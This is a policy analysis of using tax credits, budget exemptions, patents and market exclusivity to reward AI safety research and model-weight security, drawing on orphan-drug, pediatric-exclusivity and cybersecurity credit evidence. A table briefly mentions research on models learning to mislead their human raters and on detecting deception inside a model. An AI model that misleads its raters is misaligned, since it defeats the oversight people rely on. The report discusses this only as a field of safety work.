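The 2017 tax law may offer a better test, because it cut the credit to 25% but kept the seven years of exclusivity. If the credit had been driving research, trials for rare diseases should have fallen relative to trials for slightly more common ones. However, the law also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which changed the profits from every drug and makes the credit's effect harder to isolate. The exclusivity Congress grants for testing medicines in children is easier to study because it comes without a credit.

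#### Drugs that companies would have developed anyway

The original Orphan Drug Act required a company to show that it couldn't expect to recover its costs from American sales, which was a direct test of whether it would have done the research without the incentive. Companies found this difficult and expensive to prove, and few responded. In 1984, Congress let them qualify by showing that a disease affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. Government inspectors later called that number arbitrary and traced it to estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

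The new rule was easy to apply but also easier to get around. If a disease had 250,000 patients, a company could seek approval for a form of it that affected 150,000, collect the credit, and rely on doctors to prescribe the drug to the other 100,000. Yin, who calls this balkanisation, found many more trials for subdivisions of diseases with just over 200,000 patients, while companies seldom subdivided diseases that already qualified. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the official number of patients would suggest.

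He estimated that about 25% of the trials the law generated were for diseases that companies had divided in this way. Some of those trials would not have happened without the law, even though the drugs weren't really for rare diseases. But at least 10% of the law's apparent effect came from relabelling trials that companies would have run anyway.

Bagley and colleagues argue that the case for the law has weakened since then. Orphan drugs now command high prices, and their share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. Companies can also use genetic and other biological markers to define small groups of patients within a common disease. Some of these drugs would probably make money without a subsidy, yet the threshold is still 200,000 patients. An AI safety credit could become outdated much faster, since unprofitable research may become a standard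 product feature within a year.

The drug credit also has two safeguards that an AI credit would lack. Officials can check an estimate of how many people have a disease, and a drug must pass trials before anyone can sell it. Narotzki notes that Arbel and his co-author accept this difference. Their broad categories of safety spending would have to limit what qualifies, as the 200,000-patient rule does for drugs, but officials can't count safety research as easily as patients.

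### Telling safety research from capability research

Paying for better results on safety tests would avoid relying on what developers call their research, but it could reward general progress in capabilities instead. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses its title to mean presenting general progress as safety progress. The researchers combined dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into one score per model, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. On several popular safety tests, including ones for truthfulness and moral knowledge, more capable models strongly tended to score better. Tests of bias mostly didn't show this pattern.

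The models in that study are now old, and the exact correlations may not hold for current ones, but the difficulty for a tax authority remains. A more truthful model is safer in some ways, but if that improvement comes automatically with a more capable model, the government would be paying for something that customers already pay for.

An agency could pay only for safety improvements beyond those that capability gains predict. Suppose a 10-point gain on capability tests usually comes with an 8-point gain on a safety test. A developer whose new model gained 10 points on capability and 9 on safety would get credit for one point. The agency would need results from many comparable models to estimate the usual safety gain. Developers would also benefit from making their models look less capable than they are.

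A credit based on spending instead has to separate work that qualifies from work that doesn't, and a single project often includes both. The table gives three examples.

| Type of work | Probably safety research | Probably product development |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Studying how models learn to mislead the people who rate them | Routine training that makes a chatbot more helpful |
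| Interpretability | Building a method to detect deception inside a model | Finding out why a training run has stalled |
| Reliability engineering for agents | Limiting the damage when an agent makes a mistake | Raising the share of tasks an agent completes |

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down, and it then proved very valuable commercially. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A credit for all "alignment research" could therefore cover a developer's main product training. Limiting the credit to experiments on how the method fails would exclude most of that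 training, though a developer could still attach a small experiment to a large training run and claim for the whole run.

A credit is more likely to fund something new in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because few customers pay for it directly. But engineers also look inside models to fix faults and make training more efficient, and the same people may do both kinds of work with the same tools. Requiring developers to publish their methods would help, since a company has little reason to write a paper about routine debugging.

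Reliability engineering for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, is the hardest of the three. An agent that doesn't delete the wrong files is safer, and it's also what customers want. People can give more reliable agents longer and more important tasks, so the work also adds capability. A credit should probably exclude anything that mainly helps an agent finish its tasks, and cover ways to stop it, undo its actions or restrict what it can reach. Some of that work sells well too, so even this narrower credit would pay for some work developers would do anyway.

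### Diversion and relabelling

Diversion occurs when a company takes money for safety research and secretly spends it on capability. Arbel's point that elaborate cheating would be irrational is a good answer to this concern, because the sum would be small compared with the company's capability budget.

A company can relabel spending without a scheme. Its researchers carry on as before, while its tax department describes more of their work as safety. This may be legal where the definition of safety is vague. A large capability budget makes diversion pointless, but it makes relabelling more worthwhile because there is more to relabel.

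Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research, including $60 million on safety. If it relabels 3% of the other $940 million as safety work, its reported safety spending rises by $28 million, or 47%, and a 25% credit pays it another $7 million. To an outsider, the credit would appear to have greatly increased safety research.

Evidence from China is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues estimate that overstating research slightly costs companies little, but that the cost rises steeply for larger overstatements. Most AI developers might therefore relabel a little spending every year without ever attempting a large fraud. Keeping the credit modest would reduce the temptation to relabel, as Arbel expects, but it would also reduce new research.

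Auditors could look for the pattern that exposed relabelling by the Chinese companies. If a developer's reported safety spending jumps while its spending on product training falls by a similar amount, and the same people are using the same chips, it has probably relabelled the spending. To check this, an agency would need records of all the developer's research, including research for which it claims no tax credit.

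### How to measure additionality

The studies above worked because the law happened to treat similar companies or diseases differently. Congress could build such a comparison into a safety credit, which would be far easier than reconstructing one later.

Developers would first need to report a baseline of their safety staff, pay and computing power for at least a year before the credit begins, using the same definitions as the credit. These records should start before Congress announces the credit, because developers could otherwise delay research in order to claim for it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used 2007 company sizes for a similar reason. An independent group could then classify a sample of old and new projects without knowing their dates, to check whether developers had begun to use the word "safety" more loosely.

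The evaluation also needs a comparison group. Britain's size limit provided one because many companies were just above or below it, but there are too few leading AI developers for that. Congress could instead phase in the credit by research area. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes eight areas, so a lottery could choose four to receive the credit immediately and four to wait two years. Evaluators would compare the two groups of areas within each developer, which would cancel out the industry's general growth.

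Developers might respond by moving people from areas still waiting for the credit to areas that already earn it. If a developer moved $5 million of work this way, the gap between the groups would grow by $10 million without any new research, so evaluators would have to track total spending across both groups as well. If more small safety companies apply than the budget can support, a simpler method is to award the money by lottery and compare the winners with the losing applicants to estimate what would have happened without it.

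Finally, the evaluation needs an outcome measure that companies have no reason to inflate. Patents served this purpose in Britain, but many useful AI safety methods are never patented. Counting papers would also be risky if the credit required publication, because a developer could split one result into three papers. Better measures might be how often other developers adopt a method, or how outside experts rate a random sample of the work. Evaluators should count researchers' hours separately from their pay, so that a rise in salaries doesn't look like more research.

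Suppose developers' spending in the four areas with the credit rises from $50 million to $80 million, while spending in the other four rises from $50 million to $65 million. If no work has moved between the groups, the credit accounts for $15 million of the increase. Auditors find that $3 million of this is relabelled product work and another $2 million is higher pay for the same people, which leaves $10 million of new research. A 25% credit on $80 million costs the government $20 million, so each public dollar has bought 50 cents of new safety research. A before-and-after comparison would have given a figure of $1.50.

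## Has tax relief for security spending improved security?

No government appears to have shown that tax relief for security spending reduces break-ins, thefts or losses. Governments have offered it to protect farm chemicals, small firms' computers and mobile networks, but at most they recorded how many businesses claimed it and how much they received. The best-documented scheme, in Maryland, attracted so few businesses that the state's evaluators suggested ending it.

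### Farm chemicals in the United States

From May 2008 to the end of 2012, American businesses could claim a tax credit for guarding farm chemicals that criminals might turn into bombs or illegal drugs. Tax Notes' *Sec. 45O Agricultural chemicals security credit* gives the rate as 30%, up to $100,000 for each facility, less any credits the facility had already earned. A taxpayer could claim at most $2 million a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The credit was open to shops that sold mainly to farmers and ranchers and businesses that made, distributed or sprayed the chemicals.

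Blank Rome's *Congress Provides Tax Credits For Agricultural Chemicals Security* lists staff training, background checks, access controls, lighting, cameras and intrusion sensors among the costs eligible for the credit. A tax inspector can easily check most of these, because they are invoiced and stay on the premises.

The case for the credit resembles the case for subsidizing the protection of AI models. If thieves steal a tank of chemicals and make a bomb, the dealer loses the value of the chemicals, but the bomb's victims lose far more. In the simple model of security spending described earlier, the right subsidy rate equals the share of the loss that falls on outsiders. For a bomb ingredient, that share is probably well above 30%.

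It isn't clear how many businesses claimed the credit. In 2015, the Internal Revenue Service estimated that it would receive 66,000 responses a year on the credit's form. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) pointed out that the credit had expired almost three years earlier and that taxpayers could use the form only for late or amended returns. This paperwork estimate isn't a reliable measure of take-up. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chemical thefts before and after the credit, or at facilities that did and didn't claim it.

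### Small businesses in Maryland

Since 2018, Maryland has offered small businesses a tax credit for half the price of security products and services they buy from qualifying local companies. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit (BMC)* sets out the current terms. A buyer must have fewer than 50 employees in the state and can claim up to $50,000 a year. The state caps credits at $200,000 a year for purchases from any one seller and at $4 million for the whole programme.

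*Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues, 2023) found that 86 businesses had received $2.1 million through Maryland's tax credit by June 2023, an average of about $24,000 each over five and a half years. Maryland has more than 100,000 firms of the right size, so fewer than one in a thousand took part. More than half of the participating businesses claimed the credit in only one year.

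The evaluators offer several possible reasons. Some owners don't think they need protection, and in one survey only 37% of small business owners believed they were at risk of a cyberattack. Others may find security too expensive even at half price, or not know about the credit. The credit also isn't refundable, so a business that owes no state income tax gets nothing.

Awareness of the credit probably matters a good deal. Almost half of all the credits went to customers of one seller, which advertised the credit on its website. In 2019, the state approved $251,048 for that seller's customers, more than its own limit allowed, and had to take back $51,048.

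The credit also pays for purchases that businesses would have made anyway. A firm that already spends $20,000 a year on a security service can claim $10,000 without spending any more. Hill and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider ending the credit and look at alternatives such as grants. They suggest favouring new spending if the state keeps the credit. That would cut the waste, but it could give growing businesses as little incentive as the first US research credit did.

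No one knows whether the buyers became safer. The evaluators looked mainly at participation and cost, and buyers don't have to report anything after they claim the credit. Better records might not have settled the question, because an average of only 34 businesses a year received the credit through 2022. If a tenth of them would normally have a breach in a given year and the credit halved that risk, the expected number of breaches would fall from 3.4 to 1.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

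Maryland has a separate tax credit for people who invest in security companies. A bill described in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2018) extended it and moved the benefit from the company to the investor. The credit's successor covers technology companies more widely and refunds 33% of an investment, up to $250,000, with a higher rate and limit in some counties. This may help the state's security industry grow, but the companies can sell their products anywhere, so the credit is a very indirect way to protect people in Maryland.

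In 2026, Maryland's commerce department asked to expand the buyers' credit. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the bill would make the credit refundable, open it to businesses with 50 or more employees and raise the limit for each seller to $1 million. The state had been awarding a little over $400,000 a year, and the analysts assumed the changes would raise annual awards to the full $4 million.

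LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026) lists the Senate bill as having died in committee. Another tracker lists the matching House bill as enacted, but the department's page still shows the old terms. The page also has a warning that some sellers have reached their $200,000 limit for 2026. Including larger businesses would probably raise take-up, but they are more likely to be buying security already.

### Japan and South Korea

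Japan has attached security conditions to tax relief for other kinds of investment. Its Connected Industries scheme began in 2018 and covered systems for sharing and using data. A company that invested at least ¥50 million could choose an extra 30% write-off in the first year or a 3% credit, which rose to 5% if the company raised wages enough. A qualified security specialist had to confirm that the plan included adequate protection. Japan ended the scheme in 2020.

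A second scheme then offered a 15% credit, or the same 30% write-off, for 5G network equipment that met government criteria for safety, reliability and openness. The government later lowered the credit in steps and let it lapse in March 2025.

The size of the tax credit limits how much protection a government can require in return. On a ¥100 million data system, a 3% credit is worth ¥3 million. A company with no other reason to buy the required protection would give up the credit if the protection cost more than that. The 15% credit could support a much more expensive requirement.

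South Korea's Restriction of Special Taxation Act supports security through tax credits that also cover other kinds of spending. Since 2021, security equipment has qualified for a general investment credit, with a basic rate of about 1% for large companies and 10% for small ones. A 1% credit is unlikely to change whether a large company buys security equipment. The law also lists security software among the technologies that earn a higher research credit, starting at 20% for large companies and 30% for small ones.

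| Programme | Basic credit | Main limit | Known take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farm chemicals, 2008–2012 | 30% | $100,000 per facility; $2m per taxpayer a year | Unclear |
| Maryland buyers, since 2018 | 50% | $50,000 per buyer a year | 86 buyers and $2.1m by June 2023 |
| Japan, data systems, 2018–2020 | 3% or 5% | 15% or 20% of the company's tax | Unclear |
| Japan, 5G equipment, 2020–2025 | 15%, later lower | 20% of the company's tax | Unclear |
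| South Korea, equipment, since 2021 | About 1% to 10% | Minimum tax rules | Not separated from other equipment |

There seems to be no published estimate of how many breaches any of these schemes prevented. The Asian schemes would be especially hard to evaluate because companies were also buying new networks and data systems, which can give attackers new ways to get in.

### The American reviews of 2013

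In February 2013, President Obama ordered the government to develop a voluntary cybersecurity framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. He also asked the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury how to encourage companies to adopt it. Their reports are the most direct official assessment of whether tax relief is a good way to pay for security, and two of them were fairly negative.

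The Department of Commerce's *Discussion of Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners* advised against considering tax incentives any further. Many companies had asked for them, but they disagreed about which kind would work. Some doubted that a credit would save a large company enough to matter. One proposed a lower capital gains tax for shareholders of companies that joined a programme, but the department wasn't sure that this would benefit the companies themselves. It thought research credits worked too slowly to persuade companies to join. It also couldn't estimate the cost without knowing how many companies would claim, and any new relief would need an act of Congress.

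The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was more interested in the economics, and it preferred grants to tax relief. DHS's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) summarises its findings, and the longer analysis (a copy is listed as DHS, 2024) explains this preference.

Suppose one company can meet a security standard for $1 million and another needs $5 million. A fixed grant of $5 million to each would persuade both to meet it. Each would look for the cheapest method, because it would keep whatever it didn't spend, but the first company would receive $4 million more than it needed. If the government reimbursed actual costs instead, it would save that $4 million, but neither company would have any reason to keep its costs down.

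A tax credit reimburses part of the cost, so the second problem is milder. Officials must also decide which expenses the standard made necessary. DHS concluded that tax credits and subsidies end up paying for work companies would have done anyway. DHS placed grants in its top tier for effectiveness and efficiency and tax relief in its second tier, although both put much of the cost on taxpayers. The main objection was to paying for what companies spend instead of what they achieve.

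The analysis also describes some compromises. A government could let each company choose between a fixed payment and reimbursement, hoping that companies with low costs would choose the fixed payment. It could instead pay for each improvement, which would give a company far below the standard a reason to begin. Companies that already had good security would then receive only small payments.

In the end, DHS recommended further work on six types of incentive:

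- grants
- letting price-regulated companies, such as utilities, recover security costs from their customers
- insurance combined with legal protection (some states have since passed laws that protect companies with good cybersecurity from certain lawsuits)
- training and technical help
- government purchasing
- simpler regulation

The Treasury's conclusions about tax relief are less clear. A later catalogue lists its report as Treasury Department (2022) and summarizes it as describing seven options, five of them worth further consideration. The Treasury wanted incentives to match the size of the shortfall in security spending and to encourage companies to spend their own money too. Hunton's *Obama Administration Releases Incentive Reports on Cybersecurity* (2013) lists eight areas for incentives across the three reports, none of which is tax relief.

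These reviews are weak evidence that tax relief fails, because nobody had tried it. The departments had to report within 120 days, but even a preliminary version of the framework wasn't due until day 240, so they couldn't know what companies would have to buy. DHS based its rankings on judgement, earlier studies and consultation. MeriTalk reports that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications revived the idea in March 2024, when it recommended tax deductions or grants for organisations that adopt good cybersecurity practices.

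### Protecting the weights of an AI model

AI developers' security spending probably matters most to outsiders when it protects model weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer can probably stop. Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote it for the research organisation RAND.

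Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against skilled individuals making a modest effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. Reaching the higher levels requires keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, encrypting them even while the model is running, and regularly paying skilled attackers to try to break in. Nevo and colleagues expected level 5 to require years of work and government help.

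There is no reliable public estimate of what each level of security costs. Some of the spending would be easy to verify for a tax credit, but some would be nearly impossible to verify.

| Cost | Could a tax authority verify it? |
|---|---|
| Outside teams that try to break in | Yes, from contracts and test reports |
| Guards, cameras and background checks | Mostly; the farm chemicals credit covered similar costs |
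| Devices that store encryption keys | Yes, if they do nothing else |
| The developer's own security staff | Partly, because they also protect payroll and customer data |
| AI chips that encrypt data while using it | Only if someone can separate the price of that feature |
| Slower research because fewer people have access | No |

A tax credit for security could cost the government a lot of money if it covers the full price of chips. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips and the encryption feature accounts for 1% of the price. A 25% credit on the feature would be worth $7.5 million, but the same credit on "secure computing equipment" might be worth $750 million, for chips the developer needed anyway.

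The largest cost of tighter security could easily be slower work, which nobody bills the developer for. If tighter access wasted just 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, the loss would be $500 million. By comparison, a developer with 200 security employees costing $400,000 each would spend $80 million on them and get $20 million back from a 25% credit on their pay. The developer might use the credit to hire more guards and engineers but still refuse the restrictions that would do the most to protect the weights.

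Developers would probably pay for defences against competitors and ordinary criminals without public help, because weights are among their most valuable property. The case for public money is stronger at around levels 4 and 5, where the attacker is a state and much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. A tax credit for all cybersecurity spending would mostly subsidise defences at the lower levels.

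Paying for steps of improvement might work better for securing model weights. A government could pay a fixed amount when a developer reaches level 4, regardless of how much the developer spent to get there. Officials would need testers who can judge whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence agency, which is harder than checking receipts. If the testers tried to break in and failed, that would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that a better attacker would fail too.

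### Adding conditions to existing tax breaks

Governments already give much larger tax breaks for the buildings and equipment that AI depends on. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, usually in return for a minimum investment and some jobs. Virginia's legislative auditor valued the state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year, about 93 times the $10 million safety credit in Haykel's example.

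The federal government also offers an investment credit for factories that make computer chips or chip-making equipment. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend it to AI data centres, AI server production and power equipment such as transformers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. The article gives the rate as 25%, but the tax law of July 2025 raised it to 35% for property that comes into use after 2025. Covering data centres would probably need a new law, according to Tom's Hardware.

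Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre containing $7 billion of equipment, in a state with a 6% sales tax. The table compares what different tax breaks would be worth, ignoring their effect on other taxes.

| Tax break | Spending it covers | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% safety credit | $40m of safety research | $10m |
| Sales tax exemption | $7bn of equipment | $420m |
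| Chip credit, if extended, at 25% | $10bn data centre | $2.5bn |
| Chip credit, if extended, at 35% | $10bn data centre | $3.5bn |

The developer would have to spend $10 billion on safety research to earn $2.5 billion from a 25% safety credit. A condition on one of the larger tax breaks could therefore get a developer to accept security measures that no plausible safety credit would pay for, including some that slow its research. If a state required level 4 security for its exemption, and complying cost $100 million, the developer would still be $320 million better off.

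The chip credit already has a condition of this kind. Companies must repay it if they significantly expand certain chip production in China or a few other countries within ten years. A similar rule could apply to a data centre that fell below a security standard. Recapture would be a much stronger threat here than with a safety credit. With $2.5 billion at stake, a measure that cut the chance of losing the credit by 10 percentage points would be worth $250 million to the developer, compared with $5 million in the earlier example.

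States would find it harder than the federal government to make a tax exemption conditional on security. A neighbouring state could offer the same exemption without the condition, and the developer would go there if moving cost less than $100 million. States have spent years competing for data centres by offering more generous terms, so a few states acting alone are unlikely to insist on strict security.

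The owner of the building may also be the wrong company to regulate. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and the cloud company usually gets the tax break. It can guard the site and encrypt the machines, but it can't stop a developer's employee from copying weights onto a laptop. The law could grant the tax break only if the main tenant also passed an audit, though a building with dozens of tenants would need a different rule.

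A state that adds a security requirement to a tax exemption it already grants gets more security without making compute any cheaper. Extending the chip credit to AI data centres, as OpenAI wants, would make compute much cheaper for everyone who builds them, even with a security condition attached. Cheaper compute could make a race between developers more dangerous, and better data centre security wouldn't remove that risk. A security condition is therefore a poor argument for the extension, but it would be a good thing to demand if Congress had already decided to grant one.

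### Leaving security spending out of budget limits

A "fiscal exemption" can also mean that a government excludes some of its spending from the rules that limit its budget. This lets it borrow more for a stated purpose. Companies get nothing directly from the exemption, but the government may spend some of the money on grants or contracts.

In March 2025, the European Commission invited member states to use an escape clause in the EU's budget rules. A country that uses it can exceed its spending limit by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years, as long as the extra money goes to defence. The Council of the EU approved its use by 15 countries in July 2025.

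Cybersecurity spending counts under the clause only when it is part of defence. The Commission uses the defence category in the international classification of government spending, which covers armed forces, civil defence, military aid and defence research. An army's cyber unit would normally count, and so would an AI system the army buys, including the work to secure it. A grant to help a private AI company protect its weights would usually be classified as economic policy. An ordinary tax credit wouldn't benefit either, because the clause is for extra spending. The EU's rules treat a new tax cut much like new spending, so the credit would count against the normal limit.

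Two features make relabelling harder. Statisticians decide which category the spending belongs to, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, checks their figures. The clause also covers only the increase in defence spending since 2021. If a government reclassified an old police cyber budget as defence, the statisticians should make the same change to the 2021 figures, which would leave the increase unchanged.

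Germany's constitution goes further. Since March 2025, its limit on borrowing has excluded spending above 1% of GDP on a group of security purposes that includes defence, civil protection, the intelligence services and the protection of information technology systems. AI isn't on the list, but securing a government AI system would seem to count as protecting IT systems. Once total spending on the group passes 1% of GDP, each extra euro is exempt, so ministries have a reason to describe ordinary computer upgrades as protection.

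Unlike the EU's figure of 1.5% of GDP, NATO's is a spending target and does not exempt any country from budget rules. At their summit in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year on security by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% can go to wider purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks and supporting innovation. Cybersecurity clearly counts towards the 1.5%. AI security could count as network defence or innovation, depending on how a government describes it.

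The rules against relabelling look weaker here. The summit declaration lists broad purposes rather than eligible projects, and relies on annual national plans and a review in 2029. Soon after the summit, Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count because the army could use it. They backed away after the American ambassador to NATO objected.

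## Can patents, exclusivity and copyright rules reward safety work?

Patents, exclusivity and copyright rules could reward some AI safety work at little direct cost to the government, but most of these rules are poorly suited to it. A developer that finds a better safety method gains a competitive advantage by keeping it secret, while the public benefits most when every developer uses it. Arbel points out that a market for safety can make this conflict worse. If customers pay more for a reliable model, its developer has more to lose by sharing what makes it reliable.

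### Secrecy, publication and patents

In the earlier example, a method for detecting deception costs $10 million to develop and saves each of five developers $4 million. Suppose also that if only one developer has the method, it takes $3 million of business from the other four.

| What the inventor does | Inventor's gain | Combined gain of the other four | Developers using the method |
|---|---|---|---|
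| Keeps it secret | −$3m | −$3m | 1 |
| Publishes it for free | −$6m | $16m | 5 |
| Patents it and charges each competitor $2m | $2m | $8m | 5 |

Publishing and licensing are equally good for the industry as a whole, but only licensing makes the method worth inventing.

Trade secret law protects a company against theft and broken promises of confidentiality. It doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same method independently, so several developers may each spend $10 million on the same work. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the method works. Secrecy has some safety value, though, because a detailed description of a filter can help attackers get around it.

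Free publication spreads a method fastest and can bring the inventor prestige and job applicants. To get a patent, the inventor must publish a description of the method and in return can stop others from using it, usually for up to 20 years from the application.

### Arbel's compulsory licences

In April 2026, Arbel proposed requiring the owner of a patent on a safety method to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, at "modest royalty rates". FRAND comes from technical standards such as those for mobile phones, where patent owners usually promise these terms in exchange for having their inventions included. Arbel doesn't give a rate or say who would set it.

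In the example, any royalty between $1.5 million and $4 million would cover the inventor's costs and leave its competitors no worse off. The range is narrower if the method is worth less to some of them. Suppose it would save the other four developers $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. The inventor then has to charge each of them $2 million to break even, which is more than the method is worth to the fourth developer, so that developer does without it. Its users miss out on protection that would have cost almost nothing to provide. A royalty based on each developer's revenue might avoid this, if the smallest developers also gain the least.

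Setting the rate too low would also discourage inventors from applying for patents. In the original example, the inventor would do better to keep its method secret if officials set the royalty below $750,000.

### Would it work for an interpretability method?

Arbel's example is a breakthrough in interpretability. To patent one, an inventor would first have to apply in time. European patent law generally requires an inventor to apply before publishing, while American law allows a year afterwards. AI researchers often publish quickly, so many existing methods are already free for anyone to use. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, became public as a tool for language models in 2023, so nobody can now patent the basic technique.

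A new method would face a second obstacle in the United States, where patents can't cover abstract ideas, including mathematics. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. Later that year, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a patent office panel accepted that a way of training a model without making it forget earlier tasks was more than an abstract idea, because it improved how the model worked. An interpretability method that only helps researchers see what a model is doing looks harder to patent than one that also blocks deceptive answers.

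Detecting copying is probably a bigger problem. Anyone can see the seat belts in a car, but developers run interpretability tools on their own computers, and the tools may leave no trace in a model's answers. Unless a published paper or a former employee revealed the copying, a patent owner would have little evidence to bring to court.

Undetected copying raises the royalty for everyone who pays. If only two of the four competitors in the original example paid, the inventor would have to charge each of them $3 million to break even. If only one paid, the royalty would have to be $6 million, which is more than the method is worth to that competitor.

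Royalties could also slow the research. Interpretability improves when many groups try variations on one another's methods, and American patent law has almost no exception for academic research. A compulsory licence would prevent an owner from refusing a university, but the university would still have to negotiate and pay. A developer could also owe royalties on many methods, and 20 of them at $2 million each would come to $40 million.

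Patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, can reduce these costs. A report available on the Japan Patent Office's website suggests that pools of complementary AI patents could help companies adopt safety standards. It also warns that a pool can charge too much or exclude companies because of their place in the supply chain.

The nearest existing arrangement for AI is SAIL, a patent-sharing group that began in 2026 with IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among its founders (ip fray, *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*). According to CMS's *Patent licensing for AI foundation models*, its nine members each pay $25,000 a year and can use the covered patents without royalties. SAIL covers patents on foundation models, the large general models behind many AI products, and not safety methods as such. MLex reports that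 it follows the example of the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to assert patents against open-source software.

Members of a royalty-free pool trade methods instead of paying for them. If each of five developers invented and shared one method like the one in the example, each would spend $10 million and save $20 million. But a developer that invented nothing would still save $16 million from the other four methods without spending anything on research. A small membership fee wouldn't prevent this, so a pool meant to produce new safety methods would have to require its members to contribute some.

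Patent offices can also reward inventors by reviewing their applications faster. The US Patent and Trademark Office has done this for cancer treatments and climate technology, and could do the same for AI safety. Faster review would help because a safety method may be obsolete before an ordinary application is approved, but it wouldn't make copying easier to detect.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is Arbel's main example of a company that gained by sharing a safety invention. In 1958, its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt that held the chest and hips and that people could fasten with one hand. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office wasn't sure the design was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Volvo still got a patent, and Volvo Cars says it immediately made the design available to all car makers. The company began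 fitting the belt as standard in 1959.

Volvo's decision removed the conflict between inventing and sharing because the company didn't need royalties. It had already paid for the work, and it later became famous for safety. Arbel takes this as evidence that sharing an invention can benefit the company that made it, although one well-known success is weak evidence of how often that happens.

The belt's history also suggests that free access isn't enough to get a safety method adopted. Customers were sceptical at first, and Volvo didn't persuade them to accept belts in the back seat until 1967. Ford had offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Federal law didn't require belts in new American cars until nine years after Volvo made its belts standard equipment. If developers ignore a safety method because customers don't ask for it, waiving the royalty won't change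 much.

### Six extra months for testing drugs on children

There is much better evidence about market exclusivity than about patents on safety methods. Since 1997, American drug companies have been able to earn six more months without generic competition by testing a medicine on children. This is the closest tested precedent for rewarding AI safety tests with exclusivity, because the companies already had a product to sell and the government wanted to know more about its risks.

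Companies had little reason to run these studies before. *Pediatric Drug Research* (2001), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), says companies expected little extra revenue from selling the drugs for children, worried about lawsuits and had trouble finding enough patients. Earlier efforts by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including one in 1994, hadn't solved the problem.

Under the programme, the FDA sends a company a written request for specific studies, with a deadline. If the company completes them and the FDA accepts the reports, the drug's existing protection lasts longer. For example, the U.S. Code extends one five-year period to five years and six months. The extension also covers sales to adults, which usually provide most of the reward.

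The number of studies rose quickly. In January 2001, the FDA told Congress that the incentive had been "highly effective". *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports more than 300 studies and 148 changes to drug labels between 1998 and May 2008. Because earlier efforts had failed, the reward probably caused much of the early increase. Later figures are harder to interpret, since a 2003 law also allowed the FDA to require some studies in children.

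Many of the results were useful to doctors. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*, 122 drugs had new labels by the end of 2006. The changes included new safety information for 35 drugs and a finding that 24 didn't work in children. Companies might never have studied those 24 drugs in children if the reward had required favorable results.

Rewarding completed studies also has a weakness, because the results may not be made public. The National Academies found 14 active ingredients that had received exclusivity even though nothing from the studies was added to their labels. The FDA had posted no information about the results for five of them. An AI scheme that rewarded tests regardless of the results would therefore need to make publication a condition of the reward.

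#### What companies earned and buyers paid

The rewards were often far larger than the cost of the research. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study by Sinha and colleagues of 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies ran 141 trials with 20,240 children, which led to a wider approved age range for 29 drugs and a new use for three. The median net return was $176 million, and the median net return per dollar spent was $6.80.

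The returns varied widely because they depended on how well a drug was already selling. A quarter of the drugs for which Sinha and colleagues had financial data returned 80 cents or less per dollar, and another quarter returned at least $12.70, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*. An earlier study found the same pattern, with possible losses on some drugs and net returns of up to $507 million on others, a figure reported in Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Exclusivity May Overcompensate Blockbuster Products*.

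Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, estimated trial costs and exclusivity revenue for four cancer drugs. The trials cost an average of $39 million per drug, and exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million. Only one of the four drugs gained an approved use in children, and it was not ruxolitinib, which earned the most, about $741 million for two trials.

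Patients, insurers and public health programmes pay for this through higher prices. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* cites a study in which a six-month extension on three classes of drugs cost Utah's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, $2.2 million over 18 months. The projected national cost was $430 million.

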